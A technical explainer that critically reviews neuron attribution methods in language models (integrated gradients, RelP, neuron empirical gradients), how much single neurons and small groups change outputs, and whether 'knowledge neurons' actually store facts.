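The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall* uses the patching version to rank neurons in Gemma-2-2B. The top neurons had activation peaks about 93% higher than average, measured relative to each neuron's usual spread, which made them easier to interpret. This is weak evidence that influential neurons are also interpretable, because the score multiplies the gradient by a difference in activation and so favors neurons whose activations vary sharply.

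Activation times gradient is inaccurate where the output curve bends. In the France example, suppose again that "Paris" and "Rome" are the only candidates. At a margin of 5, the probability of "Paris" is 99.3% and rises by only about 0.2 percentage points per unit of activation. Multiplying this slope by the activation of 3.0 gives an estimated effect of 0.60 points, but zeroing the neuron lowers the probability by 0.96 points. The estimate would be exact if it were measured on the logit margin.

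*Integrated gradients* reduces this error by averaging the gradient along the way from zero to the actual activation. Dai and colleagues define the attribution score of a neuron with activation $\bar a$ as

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar a\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar a)}{\partial a}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar a}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\bar a\right)}{\partial a}$$

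where $P(\cdot)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value in brackets. In the France example the 20-step sum gives 0.94 points, close to the true 0.96.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact integral equals $P(\bar a)-P(0)$, which is the result of zero ablation. For one neuron, 20 gradients therefore approximate a value that one extra run would give exactly. The method saves computation only if one scales all of a layer's activations together and gets every neuron's score from the same 20 steps. The scores then add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer, and a neuron's score may differ from the effect of zeroing that neuron alone.

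To identify a fact's knowledge neurons, Dai and colleagues write several differently worded prompts for the fact and select the neurons that score above a fifth of the highest score on each prompt. They then keep only those that most prompts share, which should filter out neurons that respond to particular words or grammar. The required share starts at 70%, and they adjust it for each relation, such as "capital of", until the average fact has between two and five neurons. Because the method sets this number, it isn't evidence that the model stores a fact in so few neurons.

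Arora and colleagues' version starts from the neuron's activation on a contrasting prompt, such as one with a singular subject instead of a plural one, and measures the effect on the logit margin instead of the probability. It estimates the effect of patching, whereas Dai and colleagues' version estimates the effect of zero ablation.

### Log-probability increase

Yu and Ananiadou avoid gradients altogether. Let $h$ be the residual stream as it enters an MLP block, after the attention layer has added its output. Their score is

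$$I_i = \log p(c \mid h + a_i w_i) - \log p(c \mid h)$$

The probability $p$ comes from applying the output layer directly to the unfinished stream, as if the model ended there. The score depends on what the stream already contains, because the same added vector can change the probability a lot or hardly at all. The score uses a logarithm so that the scores of several components roughly add up.

They compared log-probability increase with seven other scores that require no gradients, including activation size alone, the length of the write vector, and the answer's rank among the tokens the neuron promotes. For each score, they zeroed the ten highest-ranked MLP neurons and measured how far the answer fell in rank, probability and log-probability. Log-probability increase performed best on all three measures. But like the direct effect, it leaves out any effect that passes through later layers,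 so it finds value neurons. They needed the separate inner-product score to find query neurons.

### RelP

A gradient includes later layers, but every nonlinear step along the way can distort it. RelP, which Arora and colleagues developed at the same time as another group, replaces these steps with linear ones when it computes the gradient. The score of a neuron on prompt $x$ with contrasting prompt $x'$ is

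$$\mathrm{RelP}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M_{\text{linear}}(x)}{\partial a_i}$$

RelP leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it holds three quantities fixed at their values on $x$: the root mean square in each normalisation step, the weights with which each attention layer mixes token positions, and the factor $\sigma(z)$ in the MLP blocks' nonlinear function $z\,\sigma(z)$.

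Gated neurons need one more rule because they multiply two terms. For a product $uv$, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives $uv$ both times, so the two scores would add up to $2uv$. RelP halves both gradients, which keeps the total score the same from layer to layer. If there is no contrasting prompt, one sets $a_i(x')$ to zero. For a neuron in the last block, the score then equals the direct effect divided by the fixed $s$, so RelP can be seen as extending the direct effect to earlier layers.

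Because the linear replacement fixes the attention weights, it leaves out any effect a neuron has on the output by changing which words a later attention layer draws on.

Arora and colleagues tested the scores on subject–verb agreement in the original model. They mean-ablated all but the top-ranked neurons to see whether the margin survived, then ablated only the top-ranked neurons to see whether it disappeared. RelP came close to a perfect result on both tests with about 200 neurons. It did better than integrated gradients in almost all settings and needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. These tests validate the selected neurons only as a group, so swapping the scores of two of them would not change the result.

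### The neuron empirical gradient

All the scores so far depend on the size of the activation, or of its difference from another value. A neuron with an activation near zero gets a score near zero, even if raising the activation would change the answer. The slope of the output with respect to the activation is more useful for someone who wants to adjust the output. Zhao and colleagues measure this slope with the *neuron empirical gradient* (NEG).

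They shift one neuron's activation by up to 10 in either direction, in steps of 0.2, and record the change in the target token's probability each time. This takes 100 runs for one neuron, one prompt and one token. They then fit a straight line through the origin, since no shift means no change. With shifts $\delta_k$ and probability changes $\Delta p_k$, the least-squares slope is

$$\mathrm{NEG} = \frac{\sum_k \delta_k\,\Delta p_k}{\sum_k \delta_k^2}$$

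Large shifts contribute most to this sum, so the NEG depends on the range. The range is ±10 because most activations in the models studied lie within it, but for some models this is very wide. BERT's nonlinear function cannot output anything below about −0.17, so a shift of −10 puts a BERT neuron in a state that no text could produce.

Most later measurements used a narrower range of ±2. A neuron counts as linear if the correlation between shifts and probability changes within this range is at least 0.95 in absolute value. By this standard, 88% to 97% of sampled neurons were linear, depending on the model, with 94% in Llama2-7B. The correlation measures how straight the line is, not how steep, so a neuron with almost no effect can count as perfectly linear.

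Linearity is hard to measure when slopes are tiny. In *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), an earlier report on the same experiments, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga found that the correlations for random Llama2 neurons rose as the range widened. If the response were a gentle curve, the correlations should have fallen. The report suggests that random noise dominated the small shifts. The neurons with the largest gradients showed the expected pattern.

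### The NeurGrad shortcut

Measuring every NEG in a large model by intervention is out of the question, so Zhao and colleagues propose an estimate they call NeurGrad:

$$\mathrm{NeurGrad} = \frac{\partial p}{\partial a}\times \operatorname{sign}(a)$$

It takes the ordinary gradient from one backward pass and reverses its sign when the activation is negative. The validation compared four estimates with NEGs measured for 100 neurons on each of 1,000 prompts, using shifts of up to ±2. These are the results for Llama2-7B.

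| Estimate | Correlation with measured NEG | Mean absolute error | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.30 | 0.0000017 | 0.149 s |
| Integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.0000012 | 19.349 s |
| Log-probability increase | 0.65 | 0.0019 | 6.086 s |
| NeurGrad | 0.81 | 0.0000013 | 0.161 s |

NeurGrad has the highest correlation and takes hardly longer to compute than the plain gradient, but integrated gradients has a slightly lower mean absolute error. Log-probability increase estimates how much a neuron contributes to a log-probability, which is in different units from a slope in probability, so its large error here doesn't mean that it estimates that contribution poorly.

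The correlation of 0.81 is NeurGrad's lowest across the six models. In the other five, it was at least 0.995. The 2024 report gave different figures, 0.98 for Llama2-7B and 0.78 for Llama2-70B, and the latter rose to 1.00 in later results. Slopes in Llama2 are so small that noise or a few unusual neurons in the sample could plausibly explain these differences, so the exact correlation for a single model deserves little weight.

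### Which way is a positive shift?

The explanation that Zhao and colleagues give for linearity does not fit their formula. They argue that for a small shift $\delta$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$p(a+\delta) \approx p(a) + \frac{\partial p}{\partial a}\,\delta$$

The slope of this line is the plain gradient. In the three BERT models, its correlation with the measured NEG was between −0.89 and −0.93. The argument instead predicts an almost perfect match for both negative and positive activations, with no need to reverse any signs. Only the gradient's sign was wrong; its size was right, since the absolute values of the two quantities had an average correlation of 0.96 across all six models.

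The simplest way to reconcile the two is that a positive shift in the experiment did not mean adding to the activation but moving it away from zero. An activation of 0.1 shifted by 2 would become 2.1, and an activation of −0.1 would become −2.1. The Taylor expansion then gives

$$p\big(a+\delta\operatorname{sign}(a)\big) \approx p(a) + \operatorname{sign}(a)\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial a}\,\delta$$

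and the slope is exactly NeurGrad. Zhao and colleagues do not state how they signed the shifts, so this is an inference, but it accounts for the pattern across models. The average activation in BERT-base is −0.04 and the highest is 4.83, which suggests that most activations are small negative numbers. Most signs would therefore flip, and the plain gradient would come out strongly negative. In Llama2-7B the average is zero. If roughly half the signs flip, the correlation should be weak, and for the three Llama2 models it was 0.30, −0.20 and 0.03.

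Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They selected the neurons with the strongest estimated slopes and shifted them by up to 1 in the direction that should raise the correct token's probability. The neurons selected by NeurGrad raised it more than those selected by the plain gradient. For small additions to the activation, no estimate should do better than the plain gradient, so NeurGrad can do better only if the shifts follow the same rule as its formula.

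In the 2024 report, Zhao and colleagues print NeurGrad with an extra minus sign, as they do in their Japanese paper, 趙, 江 and 吉永 (2025), *ニューロン経験勾配によるモデル出力の制御と言語知識表現の統合*. In BERT, where activations are mostly negative, that version would be nearly identical to the plain gradient. Yet both papers report correlations near 1 for NeurGrad and near −0.9 for the plain gradient, so the formula without the minus sign fits the data better. It is unclear whether their "gradient" is that of a loss, which falls as the probability rises. If it is, the same reasoning would mean that positive shifts move the activation towards zero.

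Either way, the sign of a NEG depends on the sign of the activation as well as the neuron's effect on the output. Suppose adding 1 to a neuron's activation always raises the probability of "Paris" by 0.02. NeurGrad gives +0.02 on a prompt where the activation is 0.1 and −0.02 on a prompt where it is −0.1, although the neuron's influence is the same. Zhao and colleagues define a "negative" neuron as one whose activation has to decrease for the probability to rise, but lowering this neuron's activation on the second prompt would make "Paris" less likely.

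The plain gradient is therefore the safer guide for controlling output by adding to an activation, and its correlation of 0.30 in the table doesn't count against it. Conclusions about the size of slopes still hold, because reversing a sign doesn't change the magnitude.

The sign does matter for the probes that Zhao and colleagues trained on NEGs to test whether slopes represent skills. Some of these probes check which answer token has the highest or lowest NEG for a given neuron. If a neuron's plain gradient is higher for "yes" than for "no" on every prompt, the gradient alone is no help in identifying the right answer. NeurGrad still ranks "yes" higher when the activation is positive and "no" higher when it is negative. A probe that uses this ranking is using the sign of the activation, so some of the skill information in the NEGs could come from that sign.

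## How much does one neuron change the output?

Almost every neuron that Zhao and colleagues tested affects the probability of a correct answer, but usually only slightly. They measure this effect with the NEG, the slope of a token's probability against shifts in one neuron's activation. Across seven models, including newer ones, between 92% and 97% of the sampled neurons were linear in six models, but only 65% were in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues don't explain this exception. The slopes in the Qwen model appear to be tiny even compared with those in the Llama models, so numerical noise may have made some linear neurons look nonlinear.

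Positive neurons, those with a NEG above zero, made up between 49% and 52% of the sample in every model, as expected if write vectors have no general tendency to favour the correct token. Raising every neuron in a random set therefore achieves little, because about half of them push the output away from the correct token.

### Slopes in BERT and Llama2

Zhao and colleagues found that more than 1,000 of BERT-base's 36,864 neurons have slopes steeper than 0.1, positive or negative. Shifting one of these neurons by 1 changes the output probability by more than 10 percentage points. They report much smaller slopes for Llama2 but give no typical value.

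One can estimate the average slope from the errors of the plain gradient, which seems to match the NEG when the activation is positive and to have the opposite sign when it is negative. The error would then be zero for positive activations and twice the slope for negative ones. Most activations in BERT-base are negative, so its mean error of 0.0061 implies an average slope of about 0.003. In Llama2-7B roughly half are negative, so the average slope should be about equal to the mean error of 0.0000017, some 1,800 times smaller than in BERT-base.

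The correct answer to one of the study's prompts is "Tokyo", the capital of Japan. The table uses these slopes to estimate how much the probability of "Tokyo" changes when one neuron shifts by 0.5 in the helpful direction.

| Neuron | Slope | Rise in the probability of "Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|
| Strong neuron in BERT-base | 0.1 | 5 percentage points |
| Average neuron in BERT-base | 0.003 | 0.15 points |
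| Average neuron in Llama2-7B | 0.0000017 | 0.000085 points |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that BERT's neurons have more influence because the model is smaller. But by the same estimate, Llama2-70B has an average slope of about 0.0002, more than 100 times that of Llama2-7B, even though it has ten times as many parameters. Unless the figure for Llama2-70B is unreliable, something besides size must affect how much influence neurons have.

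### Moving many neurons at once

Zhao and colleagues also shifted up to 4,096 random neurons together, each by up to 0.5 in the direction that NeurGrad, their gradient-based estimate, predicted would raise the probability. In Llama2-7B, the average change became marked only when they shifted more than about 1,000 neurons, and even then it was probably small in absolute terms. If the estimate above is right, shifting 1,024 average neurons would add about 0.09 percentage points, and shifting 4,096 would add 0.35. At that rate, raising the probability by 10 points would take almost 120,000 neurons, a third of those in the model.

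The effects accumulated roughly as predicted. With 4,096 neurons, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was at least 0.7 in both BERT-base and Llama2-7B. With shifts of up to 2, it stayed above 0.8 in BERT-base but was only above 0.5 in Llama2-7B. But a correlation doesn't test whether the predicted changes are the right size. In BERT-base, summing the slopes for 1,024 average neurons shifted by 0.5 gives a rise in probability of more than 150 percentage points, which is impossible, so the actual changes must have been much smaller than predicted.

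### How the probability scale hides effects

Some of this smallness comes from measuring effects in probabilities. Suppose that "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers and that $m$ is the logit margin between them. The probability of "Paris" is then $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial a} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely and approaches zero as the probability of either answer approaches 1. With more than two candidates, the formula still holds if $m$ is the log-odds of the correct token, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The table shows the slope for the invented France neuron, which always adds 0.3 to the margin per unit of activation.

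| Margin | Probability of "Paris" | Change in probability per unit of activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7.5 percentage points |
| 2.2 | 90% | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.2 points |
| 9.2 | 99.99% | 0.003 points |

The neuron has the same effect on the margin in every row, but its slope in probability varies by a factor of 2,500. Zhao and colleagues used only prompts that the model answers correctly, which favours confident answers and therefore small slopes.

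However, confidence probably doesn't explain the whole gap between BERT-base and Llama2-7B. Suppose that neurons in both models had equal effects on the log-odds and that BERT gave every answer a probability of 50%, where a change in log-odds changes the probability most. Confidence alone would then explain the gap only if $p(1-p)$ averaged about 0.00014 over the Llama2 prompts, which corresponds to a probability of 99.986%. If Llama2 gave even one answer in a hundred a probability of 90%, the average would be above 0.0009.

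The scale could also explain a different finding in the same study. Across 22 tasks, slopes were 5.36 times as large when the prompt contained worked examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the examples activate skill neurons, but examples also show the model which answer format to use. If they raised the probability of "yes" from 1% to 50%, $p(1-p)$ would grow 25-fold without any change in the neurons' effect on the log-odds.

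On a yes-or-no paraphrase task, 97% of neurons had slopes of opposite sign for "yes" and "no", and the correlation between the two slopes was −0.9996. When two tokens share nearly all the probability, raising one's probability lowers the other's, so this pattern would appear whatever the neurons represented.

Measuring in logits avoids the problem, and random neurons still have very little effect. *Do we need sparsity afterall* reports that in Gemma-2-2B, changing 100 random neurons moved the relevant logit by 0.05, while changing the 100 with the highest attribution scores moved it by 11.06. The work is exploratory and uses only a few prompts, but the choice of scale can't explain a difference this large.

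A neuron can have a large effect on a token's logit but change its probability only slightly if that probability starts near zero. In an experiment from the same post, copying a single neuron's activation from a prompt about San Francisco into one about Dallas raised the logit of "Sacramento" by 5.7, but its probability rose only from near zero to 15.4%. If the other logits stayed the same, the odds of "Sacramento" became about 300 times higher. The same logit increase would have raised a starting probability of 5.5% to 94.5%.

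### Small groups that change the answer

Researchers can control some outputs with very few carefully chosen neurons. Arora and colleagues found roughly 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, less than 0.05% of the model's 458,752.

But the 200 neurons would not produce the verb on their own. Mean ablation keeps any constant contribution from the other neurons, and the attention layers were still working. The 200 neurons supply most of the information that MLP neurons contribute about whether this particular subject is singular or plural.

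Arora and colleagues used even smaller groups in their experiment on state capitals. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six clusters, including one for Texas and one for producing a capital. They then steered each cluster by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top prediction for five of the six clusters. Suppressing the two-neuron "Texas" cluster made the model name the capital of a different state. The cluster for the general idea of a state had no such effect.

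Arora and colleagues scaled the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 to between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions. On a majority of them, this could make the model answer with the state ("Texas") instead of the capital ("Austin"), which is strong control within a fairly natural range. The neuron's automatically generated description is that it responds to "is" in statements about state capitals. It controls whether the model names a capital at all, and does so for many states, so it is not a store for the fact about Texas.

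Many more neurons visibly change the output when they are pushed harder. The *Neuron Persona Library* records how Qwen3-8B answers "Who are you?" when an experimenter pushes each of its 442,368 neurons alone, once up and once down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, pushing up one neuron in layer 7 made it answer that it was a smallpox virus.

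These pushes add a vector 0.5 to 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector at that layer. They show the effect of a write vector at extreme strength, which may be far larger than any effect the neuron has on ordinary text. Even so, the model still described itself as an AI under most pushes.

The best-known recent example of a small group of neurons changing the output comes from Cammarata (2026), an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main job and that researchers can study them directly. In the demonstration, described by Yavuz (2026) in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" was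 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91.

Even in this group, the average neuron may have little effect alone. The difference between 0.91 and 0.24 is about 3.5 in log-odds, or 0.19 per neuron if the effects add up. Removing one average neuron would then lower the probability of "Scar" from 91% to about 89%. Some neurons may have a much larger effect and others none. According to Yavuz, the public write-up does not report how Goodfire chose the size of the group or the effect of removing only part of it.

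### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz's Study 2 tests how many neurons such a group needs, using similar two-step questions in three smaller models from different families. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz calls the intermediate answer, Simba, the bridge.

For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the bridge, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" An answer "flips" if the bridge's first token then has a higher logit than the correct answer's first token. Twelve neurons have only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

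| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset, for each question that flipped | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 | 7 | 7 |

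Of the 28 questions that flipped, eight needed only one neuron and another six needed two. The *Lion King* question needed at least 4, 8 and 7 neurons in the three models. The effect grew smoothly as Yavuz patched more neurons, without a jump when the group was complete.

Whether an answer flips depends on the correct answer's starting margin as well as on the neurons. Among questions with a margin below 4, 13 of 15 had two subsets of neurons that could each flip the answer and had no neuron in common, compared with 4 of 13 among questions with larger margins. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The direction of the difference makes sense, though, because when the correct answer leads by only 1 point, many different small changes are enough to reverse the order, even if no single neuron has a large effect.

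Flips were also relatively easy on these questions because the patch pushed the models towards an error they already tended to make. The models answered only about half of the original two-step questions correctly, and their typical mistake was to give the bridge. Still, the patch raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1, as well as lowering the correct answer's by 3.7.

Some of the effect was general disruption, since activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin, by a median of 85% to 92% depending on the model. But the selected neurons were fairly specific to their question. When Yavuz used the same neurons to patch a different question with activations from its own simpler version, the margin fell by only 9% to 18%.

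The results may not carry over to larger models or to single facts. Yavuz's models have between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Yavuz's patch supplies a specific wrong answer, which may require fewer neurons than removing a right one.

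### Why random neurons do so little

Much of the contrast comes from how the neurons were selected. Yavuz ranked every neuron in the relevant layers by estimated effect, measured the top 300 individually, and kept 12. A random sample of 12 neurons from many thousands will almost never include one of those with the strongest effects.

Most neurons are weak on a given prompt partly because their write vectors point in irrelevant directions. A neuron's direct effect on the margin per unit of activation is

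$$w_i\cdot(e_c-e_r) = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert e_c-e_r\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the write vector and the direction that separates the two answers. For random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions, $\cos\theta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size. The residual stream of Llama2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so a randomly oriented write vector has only about 1/64 of the direct effect of an equally long one that points straight at the answer.

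Random effects also cancel. If $N$ neurons each move the margin by $g$ in the same direction, the total is $Ng$. If their signs are random, the total is typically about $\sqrt N\,g$. For 100 neurons, the first total is ten times the second. The selected neurons in Gemma-2-2B had 221 times the effect of the random ones, so by this rough estimate each selected neuron was about 22 times as strong as a random one.

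Another reason ablating a neuron usually has little effect is that most neurons are barely active at any given token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP units. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in these units to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Ablating a random neuron at a random token therefore usually removes almost nothing. This doesn't explain the small NEGs, because Zhao and colleagues shifted the activations whether or not the neuron was active.

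The share of neurons that matter varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model must keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. If more neurons contribute to each prediction, the average one probably contributes less, which fits Zhao and colleagues' suggestion about model size. But predicting ordinary text uses many abilities at once, so these counts don't show how many neurons a particular answer needs.

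### Redundancy and self-repair

A single ablation can also make a neuron look less important than it is, for example because of *redundancy*. Suppose two neurons both signal "France" to a later layer, and either signal is enough for that layer. Removing both neurons lowers the margin by 2 points, but removing only one leaves it unchanged, so an experimenter who ablates neurons one at a time would assign both an effect of zero.

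*Self-repair* works differently, because later parts of the model change what they do after the ablation. Suppose the France neuron is in an early layer and directly contributes 0.9 to the margin in favour of "Paris". When an experimenter sets it to zero, a later, normally inactive neuron becomes active and adds 0.6, so the measured fall is only 0.3. Yavuz cites two earlier findings of this kind. McGrath and colleagues described self-repair in 2023 as the "Hydra effect", and another group had found backup attention heads that take over when an experimenter removes the primary ones.

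Testing neurons in pairs can reveal such effects. If $\Delta(S)$ is the fall in the margin when an experimenter intervenes on the set $S$, the interaction between neurons $i$ and $j$ is

$$I(i,j) = \Delta(\{i,j\}) - \Delta(\{i\}) - \Delta(\{j\})$$

In the redundancy example it is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. A clearly positive value means that intervening on each neuron separately understates their combined effect.

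Yavuz calculated the interaction between every pair of neurons in the 12-neuron groups. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than the threshold, which allowed for numerical noise. On average, a subset's effect was about a fifth smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects, so testing one neuron at a time slightly overstated their importance. These results are weak evidence against hidden backups, because Yavuz selected neurons that have an effect individually, and a neuron that matters only when another is missing would rarely have been selected.

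A NEG already includes any compensation, because the rest of the model runs normally while the activation shifts. This net effect is the right number for someone who wants to control the output with one neuron, and in Llama2 it is usually tiny. But if the goal is to understand how the model produces its answer, a small net effect doesn't show whether the neuron contributes little or whether other parts of the model make up for its loss.

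## Do knowledge neurons hold the facts they affect?

A neuron may have a large effect on an answer that the model stores somewhere else. Dai and colleagues, who introduced the term "knowledge neuron", made the best-known case that neurons store facts. They view MLP blocks as memories, in which a neuron stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France if its input weights match the question and its write vector promotes "Paris". The neuron's own weights then link the question to the answer.

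Other neurons could affect the answer just as much without containing that link. An amplifier becomes active when an earlier layer has already made the residual stream favour "Paris", and it promotes "Paris" further. A category neuron becomes active whenever a city name is likely to come next and promotes all city names, including "Paris". Setting any of these neurons to zero lowers the probability of "Paris", so a drop in probability alone doesn't show that a neuron stores the fact.

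### The evidence from BERT

Dai and colleagues studied BERT-base with 27,738 facts of 34 kinds, such as capitals and places of birth. Each kind had an average of between eight and nine fill-in-the-blank phrasings. They selected each fact's neurons by integrated gradients and, for comparison, repeated the selection using each neuron's activation as its score.

| | Neurons chosen by attribution | Neurons chosen by activation |
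|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of the same kind | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of different kinds | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability when set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the correct answer's probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Average activation, web text with subject and answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
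| Average activation, web text with the subject only | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Average activation, random text | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The changes in probability are relative, so a fall of 29% lowers an answer's probability from 50% to about 35.5%. That is a large effect for four neurons out of 36,864. But the attribution score used to select the neurons estimates the effect of zeroing them, so a drop is almost guaranteed.

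The overlaps between the neurons selected for different facts are more informative. Many of the neurons selected by activation seem to be active on almost any text, and attribution did not select these. The neurons that attribution selected for facts of different kinds hardly overlapped. Two facts of the same kind shared an average of 1.23 of about four neurons, which suggests that some of these neurons are tied to a relation, such as "capital of", rather than to one particular capital.

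The activations in the last three rows are harder to interpret. In texts containing both the subject and the answer, the experimenters hid the answer and recorded the neurons at the blank. In texts containing only the subject, they hid a random word. The two sets therefore differ in the kind of word hidden as well as in whether the text expresses the fact, and a category neuron would produce the same contrast. One example is better controlled because the hidden word was "Dublin" in both sentences. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on a sentence stating that Dublin is the capital and 1.27 on one calling Dublin an iconic destination. The neurons therefore respond to more than the expected answer, although they may just be responding to the word "capital".

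### The editing trials

Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by changing the write vectors of about four knowledge neurons. They subtracted the old answer's word vector and added eight times that of the new answer:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - e_{\text{old}} + 8\,e_{\text{new}}$$

The old answer stopped being the top prediction in 48.5% of cases, and the intended answer replaced it in 34.4%. With the same number of random neurons, the figures were 4.7% and 0%.

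This is weaker evidence of storage than it looks. The edit adds $8a_i\,e_{\text{new}}$ to the stream, where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, so it promotes the new answer through any neuron that is strongly active at the blank, whatever that neuron did before. Random neurons are mostly inactive there, so the edit would fail on them even if no neuron stored facts. A better comparison would use neurons that are as active as the knowledge neurons but have low attribution scores.

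In a second trial, they tried to erase whole relations, such as place of birth, by setting to zero the write vectors of the 20 neurons that recurred most often among each relation's facts. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the typical probability of the correct word. Erasing place of birth raised its perplexity from 1,450 to 2,996, and raised that of other relations by only 1.1%. But BERT had little knowledge of birthplaces to erase, since a perplexity of 1,450 means that it gave the correct one a typical probability of about 0.07%. For citizenship, where the model started with a much better perplexity of 28, the rise was only 37%.

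### Grammar in two neurons

If the method finds stored facts, it should presumably find something different when applied to grammar. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on BERT in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, using sentences in which a determiner must agree with a noun, as in "those horses" but not "that horses". The same search found one neuron for singular determiners and another for plural ones. The plural neuron appeared in every search with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron in 93% of searches with "this" and 75% with "that". These neurons were in the same upper layers as the ones for facts, and were localised to a similar degree.

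Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words that had not been used to find it, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun but occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons capture which words tend to occur together, and that such patterns don't count as "knowledge".

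They also found that edits to these neurons rarely changed which word the model preferred. On the four sets of sentences for which they report figures, the edits lowered BERT's accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points. For facts, they cite another group's evaluation, in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

The low rate of reversals is weak evidence that the neurons don't store the information. BERT had chosen the correct determiner in 97% to 100% of cases, probably often by a wide margin, and a neuron can contribute a good deal to such an answer without being able to reverse it. The low rate does count against the claim that a handful of neurons contain all the relevant information. Because the search also finds neurons for grammar, its success isn't enough to show that a neuron stores a fact, though other neurons may still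 do so.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that changes the whole matrix of write vectors in one MLP block to give a fact a new answer. It nearly always works on the edited wording. But after they edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a "toothache", the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, it still described Ottawa as Canada's capital when the prompt began with "Ottawa". So the edit can't have changed one record that the model uses for every version of the question. The model could still store facts as separate associations for different wordings and for different directions of the same relation, in which case ROME changed one association and left the others unchanged.

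### The same neurons for every fact

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) more directly challenges the idea that these neurons store facts. It applies integrated gradients to the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were each among the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. If the top neurons for each prompt stored its fact, they should differ between Paris and Jupiter.

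Balogh then set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero. The correct answer's probability rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose on 17 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, barely changed on two and fell on one. Balogh suggests that these neurons promote common function words such as "the", so removing them lets through an answer that attention has already placed in the residual stream. Balogh calls this routing.

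The rise is puzzling because zeroing a neuron with a positive attribution score should lower the answer's probability. The ranking may have ignored the sign of the scores, which would put neurons that lower the answer's probability at the top. Balogh doesn't specify whether it did. The rise could also come from scaling a whole layer's activations together when computing the scores, or from interactions among the 20 neurons. If ignoring the signs explains the rise, many of these neurons would not count as knowledge neurons by Dai and colleagues' definition, which requires a high positive score.

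A separate test in the study avoids this problem. It summed the outputs of the roughly 3,040 neurons outside the routing group on each of 160 factual prompts, and checked where the correct answer ranked in the total. The correct answer ranked in the top ten for only 18 prompts, most of them with a nearly fixed completion, such as "300,000 km per second". For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. This is good evidence that GPT-2 Small does not retrieve most facts in its last MLP block.

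Other MLP blocks may still store facts. Balogh accepts earlier evidence that MLP blocks in middle layers promote correct answers, and argues that the last block has a different task because it receives a nearly finished prediction. Balogh predicts a similar arrangement in the last block of deeper models but doesn't test this, and leaves open whether it applies to BERT. Recurring neurons can hardly explain Dai and colleagues' results, since two facts of different kinds shared only 0.09 neurons on average in BERT.

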